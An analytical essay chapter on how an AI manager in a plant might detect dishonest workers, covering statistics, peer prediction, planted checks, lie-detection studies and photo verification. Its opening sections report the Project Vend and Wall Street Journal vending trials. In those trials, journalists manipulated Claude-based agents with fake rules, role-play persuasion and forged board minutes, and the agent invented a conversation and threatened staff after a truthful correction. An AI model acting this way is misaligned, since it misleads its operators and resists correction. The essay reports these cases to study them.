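The closest trials with current AI systems are much more light-hearted. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs ran Project Vend, which put a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge.

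Claudius refused to take orders for sensitive items or help customers make harmful substances. But customers talked it into handing out discount codes, and it gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it said it would abolish discount codes, then brought them back within days.

The designers misled Claudius too. Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler without telling it, and the email tool Claudius used to contact suppliers could not send real emails. An AI that relied only on such messages could easily mistake two reports from the same people for independent evidence.

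Claudius could also be suspicious of the wrong person. It once invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an Andon Labs employee told it that Sarah did not exist, Claudius became annoyed and threatened to find someone else to restock the shop. A plant AI that reacted this way to a truthful correction would discourage cooperative workers from correcting it.

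Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes AI agents, based on six models, that ran seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. People at each site tried to fool the agents, often several times a day. Andon Labs called all the agents "very sycophantic", meaning they went too far to please. One agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible helped it resist such requests.

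*Project Vend* (2025) reports that Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 for the second phase, and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became its chief executive. Anthropic also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which was one of the most useful changes. Anthropic did not add new defences against manipulation.

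The shop did much better in ordinary business, and weeks with a loss became rare. The chief executive helped less than it first appeared to. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the chief executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both agents used the same underlying model. An AI that had a copy of itself review its workers' reports could expect the same problem.

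Claudius still believed claims it had not checked. During a vote on the chief executive's name, a staff member said that everyone in their part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It eventually announced that an employee named Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and the project's human overseers had to intervene.

### The Wall Street Journal trial

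In mid-November 2025 Anthropic extended the test to a newsroom. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the columnist Joanna Stern, describes the three weeks that followed. The machine had no sensors or locks. Stern loaded and logged the goods herself, and customers recorded their purchases on a touch screen, so Claudius could track the stock only through what people entered.

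The first version of Claudius used Claude Sonnet 3.7. It held firm with a handful of users but weakened after the Journal let nearly 70 journalists into the chat. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, took more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it then announced two hours of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told it that it was breaking a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging. The rule was fake, but Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

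After a week, Anthropic supplied a second version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash as chief executive. This version refused price cuts and special requests for a while. Long then produced a forged document about the company's legal purpose and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all sales for profit.

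Both agents recognised the danger at first. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, in what looked like an attempted fraud. Seymour sensibly replied that Long had to get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that it kept its own authority until then. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

The agents had already identified the forgery, so their failure was mainly that they did not stick to that conclusion. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the growing record of messages may have filled Claudius's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, causing it to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer safeguards than the Claude models it offers to the public. A fixed rule in the software, such as one that blocked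 free sales until a named person confirmed them through a separate account, would not have depended on the agents' memory.

These trials tested only part of what a hostile worker could do. The journalists lied about rules and authority to get free goods, but nobody reported a false stock count to see whether Claudius would notice. The journalists also knew they were in a test and had little to lose if Claudius caught them. A worker with a grudge might be more patient and tell fewer, more plausible lies.

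### Do newer models do better?

There is only weak evidence that newer models are harder to deceive, although they have become better at running shops. The second version at the Journal resisted for longer before it gave in, but it also had a chief executive and faced people who had already practised on the first. In the 2026 Fortune trial, the purchasing agent refused a request backed by a forged hotel letter, but it also refused some genuine requests.

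A worker may not need to deceive an AI manager to get away with poor work. The Next Web reports that one worker managed by Luna, which runs on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It warned the worker and arranged extra training, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. Under a manager this forgetful, a hostile worker could be as slow and unreliable as the OSS recommended with little need for an excuse.

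No one appears to have repeated the Journal's trial with the strongest models of late 2026. Those models might detect a forged board paper more consistently, since a careful reader can find signs of forgery in the document itself. Better reasoning would help less with a false entry of "oil normal", which contains no such signs.

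## How much can questioning workers and comparing their accounts reveal?

A single entry of "oil normal" may give the AI no reason for doubt. But if the AI asks more questions, or asks more people, a false answer may contradict a true one. Questioning needs no instruments. Mathematicians have also worked out how many extra questions a false answer can make necessary.

### Finding the cause when some answers are false

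Suppose the soft parts have sixteen possible causes and a worker truthfully answers yes-or-no questions about them. Each question can halve the list, so the AI needs four. Now suppose one of his answers may be false, through a lie or a mistake, and the AI doesn't know which answer it is. Mathematicians call this the Rényi–Ulam game, after Alfréd Rényi, who described it in 1961, and Stanisław Ulam, who later thought of it independently. The AI could ask each question twice, and a third time if the answers differ, which would take up to nine questions, but a better method takes seven.

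To see why six are too few, count the possible sequences of answers. For any one cause, a worker who gives at most one false answer can respond to q questions in q + 1 ways, because he either tells the truth throughout or answers exactly one of the q questions falsely. The sixteen causes therefore need 16(q + 1) sequences between them. If two causes shared a sequence, the AI could not tell them apart, and only 2^q sequences exist, so:

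2^q ≥ 16(q + 1)

With six questions, the left side is 64 and the right side is 112. With seven, both sides are 128.

The AI numbers the causes from 0 to 15 and writes each number as four binary digits. The first four of the seven questions ask for one digit each. The other three are checks, and each asks whether a group of three digits contains an odd number of ones. The groups are digits 1, 2 and 4, digits 1, 3 and 4, and digits 2, 3 and 4. If the worker gives a false answer about digit 1, the first two checks disagree with his earlier answers. A false answer about digit 4 makes all three checks disagree, and a false answer to a check question affects only that check. Every false answer leaves a different pattern of disagreements, so the AI can find and correct it. The website Theorem of the Day describes a similar method, also with seven questions fixed in advance.

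*LIAR!* (Spencer, 2003) shows that the same counting works for more lies, with any number of possibilities. With sixteen causes, two false answers raise the minimum to ten questions, and three raise it to thirteen. With a hundred possible causes and only ten questions, a single lie can prevent the AI from being certain of the cause.

The AI needs fewer questions when some causes are more likely than others. According to *The Entropy of Lies* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2021), when up to k answers may be false, the best strategy takes roughly H + kH₂ questions. H is the sum of μ log₂(1/μ) over all the causes, and H₂ is the sum of μ log₂ log₂(1/μ), where μ is the probability of each cause. For sixteen equally likely causes and one lie, this gives 4 + 2 = 6, which is slightly too low because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If four causes share three quarters of the probability equally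 and the other twelve share the rest equally, the estimate falls to about 4.8.

A worker may lie many times over a long investigation. In *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, Spencer and Winkler (1992) found the largest share of false answers that a questioner can cope with under each of three sets of rules.

| Limit on the worker's lies | Threshold |
|---|---|
| At every point, at most a share r of his answers so far are false | 1/2 |
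| At the end, at most a share r of all his answers are false | 1/3 |
| As in the second row, but he sees every question before answering any | 1/4 |

If r is below the threshold, the AI can always find the cause, and doubling the number of possible causes adds only a fixed number of questions. No strategy guarantees finding the cause if r is above the threshold.

The threshold of one third comes from what a liar can do when three causes remain. Whatever the AI asks, he can choose an answer that fits at least two of them. He does this until the answers against one cause equal a third of all the planned questions, then splits the remaining lies between the other two. Neither of these ends up with more than a third of the answers against it, so either could be the true one.

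Seeing the questions in advance helps a lying worker because, in any long list of questions about many causes, at least two causes have the same true answers to about half the questions. If he lies on half of the remaining questions, a quarter of the total, his answers fit both causes equally well. An AI that suspects a worker should therefore ask him one question at a time instead of sending the whole list.

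The person answering in the game knows the solution, but a furnace worker doesn't know why the parts are soft, so the AI has to ask about things he can observe. There may be no observation that divides the possible causes in half. Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (1991), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*, worked out separate limits for different kinds of question. The guarantees also depend on the AI knowing how often the worker might lie, and a hostile worker has no reason to keep to that rate.

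### Asking several workers

If three workers independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 15.6 per cent of the time. All three are wrong 1.6 per cent of the time, and exactly two are wrong 14.1 per cent of the time. This is a fairly small improvement over asking one worker, and its size depends on which three workers are asked.

| Three workers | Majority is wrong |
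|---|---|
| Independent, each wrong 25% of the time | 15.6% |
| Same, but half the time all three repeat one person's answer | 20.3% |
| All three always repeat one person's answer | 25% |
| One always lies, and two are independent and wrong 25% of the time | 43.8% |
| Two agree to lie | 100% |

One determined liar among three workers makes the majority much less reliable than a single honest worker. The two honest workers can outvote the liar only if both are right, which happens 56 per cent of the time.

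Agreement is also less reassuring when workers influence one another. If yes and no are equally likely to be true, and three independent workers agree, the chance that they are all wrong is 3.6 per cent. If they repeat one person's answer half the time, the chance is 18 per cent. The AI won't know how often they repeat one another. Three workers who have just discussed the soft parts over lunch may honestly believe that they all remember a quiet tank.

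The AI should therefore question workers separately and soon after the event, before they have discussed it with one another. If it suspects collusion, it could ask about details they are unlikely to have rehearsed, such as who opened the furnace door or where the basket was when the noise began. Two people who agreed to say that the oil was quiet may not have agreed on these details. But honest witnesses also forget and contradict one another, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask more questions.

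### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Paying a plant's workers a bonus for agreeing with one another would encourage them to guess the usual answer. The oil is normally clean, so a worker who hears a faint crackle would earn more by writing "no crackle" like everyone else.

Peer prediction avoids this problem by paying each worker according to how well his report predicts a colleague's. It rewards truthful reports without anyone checking the facts. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the method to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser.

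Suppose there is water in the tank 10 per cent of the time. Each of two workers hears a crackle 75 per cent of the time when there is water and 5 per cent of the time when there is none. If the first reports a crackle, the AI calculates a 49 per cent chance that the second will report one too. If the first reports no crackle, the chance is 7 per cent. Call this chance p, and let x be 1 if the second worker does report a crackle and 0 if he doesn't. The AI pays the first worker $10 × (1 − (x − p)²). If his colleague is honest, his average pay is:

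| What he heard | Pay if he reports a crackle | Pay if he reports none |
|---|---|---|
| A crackle | $7.50 | $5.76 |
| No crackle | $7.61 | $9.35 |

Whatever he heard, he earns more by telling the truth. Over many checks, two honest workers average $9.13 each.

But if the two agree to always report no crackle, each earns $9.95 per check without going near the tank. Neither can earn more by breaking the agreement, so it is as stable as honest reporting and pays better. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) notes that the original method often has untruthful equilibria (stable patterns of behaviour like this one) that pay more than the truthful one.

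Later methods compare reports on many loads and pay for the information that two workers' reports share, as *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) explains. If everyone always writes "no crackle", the reports share no information and the workers earn nothing. Workers can still keep to such an agreement. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023), uninformative reports remain an equilibrium, although they earn nothing for anyone after the first person.

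Workers can also collude on reports that look informative. If both swap "crackle" and "no crackle", their reports share exactly as much information as honest ones. *Equilibrium Selection* proves that, for a large class of payment methods that don't require knowing in advance how likely each observation is, some such relabelling always pays at least as much as telling the truth. The workers could do better still by both reporting a crackle on every eighth load. Their reports would then share about 0.54 bits per load, compared with 0.09 for the two honest workers, so a scheme that paid in proportion to shared information would pay the colluders about six times as much.

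People don't always respond to these payments as the theory predicts, even when they don't collude. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cites laboratory experiments in which some participants did not tell the truth. The experimenters had told them only what each combination of reports would pay, so an AI might do better by explaining that honesty is in their interest. The method might work reasonably well in a large crowd of strangers, but workers in a small plant know one another and can easily agree on what to write. A hostile worker may also be willing to give up $1.74 to hide a crackle.

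### Planted parts

An AI that already knows the answer to a question can check a worker's answer without comparing it with other workers' answers. Companies that hire people online to label pictures or text commonly mix in items with known answers. The AI can do the same in the plant by mixing in parts whose hardness it already knows.

A worker who invents every reading will probably fail on the first planted soft part. One who invents a tenth of them is harder to catch. Suppose that an honest worker misreads 2 per cent of planted parts, and that anyone who invents a reading for a planted part gets it wrong. The occasional inventor will then fail on 11.8 per cent of them. After 20 planted parts, the results would be:

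| Rule for suspecting a worker | Honest worker suspected | Occasional inventor suspected |
|---|---|---|
| One or more failures | 33% | 92% |
| Two or more failures | 6% | 70% |

If the AI confronted workers after one failure, it would confront a third of the honest ones. The second rule is fairer but misses nearly a third of the inventors. The AI could respond to a first failure by planting more parts.

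These calculations hold only if nobody can recognise a planted part. If the soft parts have an unusual scratch, workers will learn to measure those and invent readings for the rest. A colluding colleague can also tell them which basket contains the planted parts. Some events can't be planted, and the AI can hardly arrange for a basket of hot steel to jam, for example.

An easier test is to ask about things the AI already knows. If the supplier has told it that today's steel arrived in four bundles, it can ask the worker how many he unloaded. A wrong answer is a reason to look more closely, though a right one proves little about the oil check. The AI shouldn't ask workers to confirm events that it has made up, because a suspicious worker who discovers the trick has another reason to distrust it. It can tell everyone that some questions are tests without saying which ones, and this may also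 deter workers from making things up.

### Tests for invented numbers

People are bad at making up random numbers. They tend to avoid repeating digits and to stay close to the value they expect, so an AI can look for these habits in the log.

The best-known digit test uses Benford's law, which predicts that in many collections of numbers about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. The law suits numbers that range from tens to millions, such as invoice amounts, but is useless for hardness readings between 45 and 55, which all begin with 4 or 5.

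Checking the last digit is more promising. If the gauge shows tenths of a point and readings spread over several points, each final digit should appear about 20 times in 200 readings. If a worker's log has 40 readings ending in 0, 40 ending in 5 and 15 for each other digit, the chi-squared statistic is 50, well above the 5 per cent cut-off of 16.9. Chance almost certainly didn't produce that pattern. But an honest worker who rounds to the nearest half point would produce an even stronger one, so the AI should ask about rounding before it suspects invention.

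Too little scatter may be a better clue. Suppose honest readings on this steel have a standard deviation of 2 points, but a worker's last 20 readings have a standard deviation of 0.8. Fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20 honest readings would vary so little. The AI needs trustworthy earlier measurements to know that 2 points is normal, and it should consider whether the new batch is more uniform than earlier ones.

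Researchers have identified invented scientific data by examining its scatter. In *Just Post It* (2013), the psychologist Uri Simonsohn described two cases of fabrication he had detected from published statistics, including standard deviations that were too similar across groups. In *Detection of Data Fabrication Using Statistical Tools* (2019), Chris Hartgerink and colleagues asked researchers to invent results for well-known psychology experiments, then compared them with real ones. Tests of scatter and of the relations between variables distinguished invented results from real ones fairly well, but digit tests did no better than chance. Hartgerink and colleagues advised against applying such tests automatically.

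Survey researchers also look for copied answers. Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins proposed in 2016 that pairs of nearly identical questionnaires could be a sign of fabrication. Researchers at the Pew Research Center objected that honest answers can also match closely, especially when people have much in common. Similarly, honest log entries for two uneventful night shifts at a plant should look almost the same.

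A worker who invents readings by hand may find the relations between them hardest to fake. For example, after a long transfer to the oil, thin parts should lose more hardness than thick ones. A worker who makes up both the transfer times and the hardness readings may not think of this.

A worker who fabricates a report can have a language model invent the details. He can ask for 20 hardness readings with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 2 and natural final digits, along with a remark about a basket that stuck for a few seconds. A spreadsheet could already generate the numbers, but it couldn't write the remark or answer the AI's follow-up questions. Online workers began using language models for paid writing soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that a substantial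 share of the people they had hired to summarise medical abstracts had used one.

Polished writing is weak evidence of invention, because an honest worker may use a language model to translate or tidy his notes. The AI would do better to test the log against facts that the worker's language model wasn't given, such as the fact that a planted part is soft. The model can invent a plausible reading for that part, but it has no basis for reporting the part as soft.

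### Can the AI tell from the wording?

Most people are poor at spotting lies from what someone says or how they say it. Bond and DePaulo's *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no special training or aids. On average, the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of lies and mistook 39 per cent of truths for lies.

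Language models have done about as well. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 statements to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The statements were hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception, and for half of the judgments the model also received passages from academic work on that theory. The passages did not significantly change accuracy.

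The choice of theory mostly changed how readily the models called a statement a lie. The theory that honest people give more checkable details made the models very suspicious, while the theory that most communication is honest made them very trusting.

| Judge | Accuracy | Lies recognised | Truthful statements called lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without aids | 54% | 47% | 39% |
| Four language models, without extra passages | 54.6% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
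| Same models, theory of checkable details | 55.2% | 78.3% | 60.6% |
| Same models, theory that most people are honest | 57.9% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

The last two rows combine results with and without the extra passages. In signal detection terms, the prompts moved the threshold but did not make lies much easier to tell from truths. The figures in the second row give a d′ of about 0.15, compared with about 1.42 for the weapons-plant inspectors who looked for defective parts.

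An earlier model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, could be even more likely to judge that people were lying. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), it judged recordings of people and reached at best 57.7 per cent accuracy. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone’s lying?*, reports that in one of the twelve experiments it recognised 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truths, which means it judged about four in five honest people to be lying.

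Some published results are much better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 computer models, most of them trained on examples of true and false statements. Average accuracy was 74.4 per cent on sets with equal numbers of true and false statements. Large language models did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly used them without training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so it missed models released since.

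Those figures probably overstate how well a trained system would do in a plant. Accuracy fell by nearly 5 points when researchers tested a model on different data, and in some earlier studies it fell to chance when the subject changed. Only about an eighth of the research reports used statements that anyone could verify. In the most popular collection of fake hotel reviews, the genuine ones came from a travel website and the fake ones from paid online workers, so a model could score well by recognizing where a review came from.

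The best recent result for language models has a similar problem. According to Markowitz and Levine's 2026 paper, the models in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) were right nearly 80 per cent of the time on court testimony, but did only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Loconte and colleagues give trial transcripts as an example of material in which researchers use the court's decision to infer which statements are lies. A model that agrees with the court is not necessarily detecting lies. In the 2026 test, the four language models also judged court testimony from the same collection and were right only 56 to 64 per cent of the time with six of the seven theories.

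Dishonest workers often mix lies with the truth, which makes the lies harder to detect. *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025) tested models on otherwise true accounts in which people had embedded lies. The best model, a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, was right 64 per cent of the time. A log of a real shift in which only the oil check was invented would pose the same difficulty.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that language models tended to call true statements lies when the facts seemed implausible or the story inconsistent. They often accepted lies that had an honest tone and a coherent story. An AI that makes these errors might distrust a tired worker who truthfully reports something strange, and believe a smooth account written by another language model. Better reasoning does not necessarily prevent this. *Reasoning Isn’t Enough* (2025) found that reasoning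 models, which work through a problem before answering, were less inclined to believe statements than other language models were, but more inclined than people. Several advanced models recognised truths well and lies badly.

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, which may be better at spotting contradictions in a long account.

False accusations become a serious problem when most reports are true. If 50 of 1,000 log entries were lies, an AI with the average error rates of the four language models would flag 22 of the lies and 360 true entries. Only about 6 per cent of the flagged entries would be lies, hardly better than the 5 per cent expected from picking entries at random. A system that was right 74.4 per cent of the time about both truths and lies would flag 37 lies and 243 true entries, raising the share to 13 per cent. This would be useful for choosing which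 entries to audit, but a poor basis for punishing anyone.

How the AI asks questions may help more than how it analyses the answers. Loconte and colleagues cite a review in which accuracy was 71 per cent for interviews designed to make lying mentally harder and 56 per cent for standard interviews. Researchers still dispute how well this approach works. Markowitz and Levine write that evidence and confessions are the best ways to detect deception, and their tests allowed neither. An AI in a plant, however, can ask for details that lead to evidence. If a worker says that he freed a jammed basket with a colleague's help, it can ask the colleague before the two can talk.

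## What can photographs and video confirm?

If the AI doubts an entry of "oil normal", it can ask the worker for a photograph of the tank. A fresh picture would at least show that he went there. But oil containing 0.1% water can look much like clean oil, so the picture may not show whether the oil is contaminated. A photograph of the furnace display would help more, because the worker was reporting a number on a screen, which a camera can record.

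### What a camera can show

| Fact | What a picture can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Furnace temperature | The number on the display | Whether the probe has drifted |
| Type of steel | The label on the bundle | Whether the steel matches the label |
| Loading of the basket | Whether parts in the top layer touch | The layers underneath |
| Transfer to the oil | On video, the seconds between furnace and tank | How much heat the parts lost |
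| Surface damage | Dents, rust, and wide cracks in clean metal | Fine cracks, and any inside the part |
| Bolts | Whether a bolt is in place | How hard it clamps |
| Quench oil | The level, foam or an obvious change of colour | A little water, or a burnt smell |
| Hardness | The reading on the tester | Whether the tester was accurate |

Some of these pictures only confirm what another report says. A photograph of the label on a bundle shows what the supplier claims about the steel. A photograph of the furnace display makes it harder for the worker to miscopy or invent the temperature, but if the probe has drifted, the temperature on the display will be wrong.

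A bolt can look right and still be too loose. It holds a joint together by stretching slightly, and mechanics usually control the stretch by tightening to a set torque. The tension is roughly T / (K × d), where T is the torque, d is the bolt's diameter and K depends mainly on friction. On a 12-millimetre bolt tightened to 100 newton-metres, a K of 0.20 gives a tension of about 42 kilonewtons. If oil on the threads lowers K to 0.15, the same torque gives about 56 kilonewtons, but a photograph of the torque wrench would look the same.

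The AI can sometimes ask a worker to make a hidden property visible. For example, a worker can spread coloured dye on a part, wipe it off and apply a white powder, which draws the dye back out of any crack that reaches the surface. Water-finding paste on a dipstick changes colour where it touches water at the bottom of an oil tank, though it can miss small amounts mixed into the oil.

A hardness test can also leave a mark that can be photographed. The Vickers test presses a diamond pyramid into the metal, and the hardness is 1.854 times the force divided by the square of the dent's diagonal. With a force of 30 kilograms, the diagonal is about 0.33 mm in steel with a Rockwell C hardness of 50 and 0.38 mm in steel with a hardness of 40. The AI could measure that difference in a photograph taken through a microscope with a scale in view, but it would still need to know that the dent was in the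 right part.

### When the worker chooses the picture

A genuine photograph can mislead if the worker chooses what it shows. He can frame the picture to exclude parts that are touching each other. He can also photograph the furnace's temperature display at 850°C, then load the furnace after it has cooled to 820°C. If the AI asks for a picture of one part from a batch of 40, he can pick the cleanest.

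The AI can reduce this problem by choosing the parts itself. Suppose 8 of the 40 parts have visible damage. If the AI picks five at random, it has a 69 per cent chance of including at least one damaged part, and with ten the chance is 92 per cent. This works only if the parts already carry numbers that the worker can't move from one to another. The AI should also announce its choice at the last moment, so the worker has no time to clean up the parts it picked.

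A cooperative worker can frame a picture badly too, because he photographs what he thinks matters. If he believes the furnace is at fault, he may send six close-ups of the furnace and none of the puddle beside the quench tank. The AI could ask for a wide view of the area before any close-ups, because it might notice something he would not have thought to mention.

### How well do AI models inspect images?

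*MMAD* (2024) tested language models that accept images on 39,672 questions about 8,366 industrial pictures. The best model, GPT-4o, averaged 74.9 per cent, far below what industry needs. The paper also tested people, and its results by question type are more informative than the average.

| Question | GPT-4o | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a defect? | 69% | 87% | 95% |
| Where is it? | 56% | 86% | 92% |
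| What kind of defect is it? | 66% | 66% | 75% |
| What does it look like? | 73% | 71% | 83% |
| What might its effects be? | 83% | 82% | 94% |
| What is the product? | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Other questions about the product | 83% | 70% | 80% |

GPT-4o was better than the experts at naming products but much worse at finding defects, which is what the plant needs. Guessing would score 50 per cent on the first question. Later claims that AI has beaten human experts on this benchmark should be read with the same distinction in mind. *AnomalyR1* (2025) reports that a small model trained for inspection surpassed experts, but only at classifying and analysing the products, where GPT-4o had already surpassed them.

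These results are old, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably do better. But they may do worse at real inspection than the benchmark suggests. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises *MMAD* for its multiple-choice format, because an inspector in a plant asks open questions, without a list of answers to choose from. A worker's photograph may also be blurred, badly lit or taken from an odd angle.

Software built for one inspection task can do much better than a general model. The method in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth et al., 2022) compares pictures of products with stored pictures of defect-free ones. On a standard set of images, it ranked a random defective item as more suspicious than a random defect-free one up to 99.6 per cent of the time. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 3.75, compared with 1.42 for the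 weapons-plant inspectors. The two tests used different objects and defects, and the software had the advantage of consistent photographs. A plant could get some of this advantage by fixing a camera and lamp above a bench and having workers place each part on the same mark.

### Reading a dial

Most people can read a dial without training, but AI models have been surprisingly poor at it. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that models could often read the printed numbers but misjudged the pointer's position. The error could be large even when the model's explanation sounded sensible.

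Reading a moving needle on video is even harder for models than reading a steady dial in a still photograph. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro on videos of a circular gauge, a linear gauge and a Vernier scale (a sliding scale for fine measurement) moving at various speeds. The models had trouble following the needle and interpreting the scale, and Fu and colleagues judged them too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring. Newer models may have improved.

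The camera's position can also cause an error, because the pointer sits slightly in front of the scale. Suppose a dial covers 0 to 1,200°C over three quarters of a circle with a radius of 50 mm, and the pointer is 3 mm in front of it. A camera 30 degrees to one side can shift the apparent reading by 3 × tan 30°, or 1.7 mm, which is about 9°C. A worker who photographs the dial from the wrong side could therefore unintentionally conceal a good part of the furnace's narrow temperature margin.

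The AI should ask the worker to type the number as well as send the picture. If the two don't match, it can ask for another photograph taken from straight ahead before blaming the worker. A digital display avoids most of these difficulties.

### Old, staged and generated pictures

The easiest way to fake a photograph is to send an old one. If a tank looked fine on Monday, a worker can send Monday's picture again on Tuesday. Software can recognise an identical file or a copy that someone has cropped or brightened. But genuine photographs of the same tank from the same spot also look alike, so a close match is only a reason to ask for another picture. The date stored in an image file is weak evidence, because free software can change it.

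India's rural jobs programme has received misleading photographs on a large scale. From 2023, it required supervisors to upload photographs of workers twice a day, with the time and place attached. In July 2025 the ministry in charge warned state governments that people were uploading irrelevant pictures and photographs of other photographs. The number of workers in the pictures sometimes differed from the number on the attendance record. The ministry told local officials to check every photograph, which suggests that many had gone unexamined.

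A worker can also stage a photograph. He could put a good part from last week on the tester and photograph the reading beside today's batch label. The image would be recent and unedited, but it would falsely imply that the part came from today's batch. Staging a photograph takes more effort than typing a false number, so requiring photographs will probably deter a careless worker more than a hostile one.

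Image generators have made it much easier to fake a photograph. In December 2025 Byrne Hobart, a writer in Austin, Texas, said a driver for the delivery company DoorDash accepted his order, immediately marked it as delivered and submitted an apparently AI-generated picture of the order at his front door. TechCrunch reported that another customer in Austin described the same experience with a driver using the same name. DoorDash said it had permanently removed the driver's account. The evidence that AI made the picture is mainly its appearance, and neither Hobart nor DoorDash showed how the driver produced it.

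Hobart guessed that the driver had found a picture of his door from an earlier delivery in the app. If so, the driver used an honest driver's photograph to make a false one. An AI that stores every picture of the plant should limit who can open the archive. Hobart could look outside and see there was no food, but an AI may have nobody at the tank except the worker who sent the picture.

People are not good at recognising generated images. In a Microsoft experiment published in 2025, about 12,500 people judged whether images were real or generated and were right 62 per cent of the time. Detection software can do better, but it may miss images made by newer generators.

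### Codes, live video and worn cameras

To rule out an old picture, the AI can send the worker a random code to write on a card and include in the shot. A genuine photograph of the code must have been taken after the AI sent the code and before the picture arrived. If the AI sends the code at 14:02 and receives the picture at 14:04, a genuine photograph must have been taken in those two minutes.

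But a worker can now use an image editor to paste a code into an old picture in seconds. A photograph is harder to fake if the AI asks him to change the scene, for example by hanging the card from the basket's handle and photographing it from the left and then from the right. To fake this, he would have to get the shadows and the background right in both pictures. The AI should vary its requests, because a worker who knows the angle in advance can prepare for it.

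With live video, the AI can also control the order of events. It could ask the worker to show the number on a part, put the part on the tester and take the reading, all while keeping the part in the frame. This would prevent him from swapping parts, as he could between two photographs. The video would also record how long a basket took to reach the oil, which no later audit could determine.

A prepared fraudster can fake live video. In early 2024 an employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including a supposed finance chief, were fakes. Making unexpected requests during a call may help expose a fake, since the forger has to respond at once. This will become less effective as software gets better at altering live video.

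With a camera on his helmet or chest, a worker wouldn't have to stop to take pictures and would have less choice about what to record. He can still turn away or cover the lens, and the basket may block the view. In the bicycle-repair experiments, a head-worn camera gave the helper a narrow view and did not make repairs faster. Recording people all day also intrudes on their privacy, and it may make a worker who already distrusts the AI distrust it more.

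Recording may not change what people do, either. In 2019, David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock reported that body cameras had no detectable effect on the use of force or on complaints from the public in a randomised trial with more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC. Police work is very different from hardening steel, but the result is a reason not to assume that a worker will be careful because he is wearing a camera.

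### What a signature vouches for

A camera can also sign its pictures cryptographically. A group of technology and media companies, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a common standard for this, and Google's Pixel 10 phones support it. In outline, signing works like this:

1. The camera keeps a secret key in a protected chip.
2. When someone takes a picture, the camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file.
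3. It signs the hash with the secret key, together with details such as the time.
4. The AI checks the signature with a matching public key and recalculates the hash.

If both checks succeed, the file came from a device with that key and hasn't changed since it was signed. If a worker edits the photo to change the number on the display, the signature will no longer match. If he generates a picture elsewhere, it won't have a valid signature from the plant's camera.

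The signature authenticates the image file, but it doesn't show that the scene is what the worker claims. If the worker photographs a screen showing last week's picture of the tank, the camera will still produce a valid signature. Sony has added depth information to some of its signed images to help detect this, because a screen is flat. Depth information doesn't help if the worker stages the scene by photographing a sound part from last week in place of today's, because both are solid objects.

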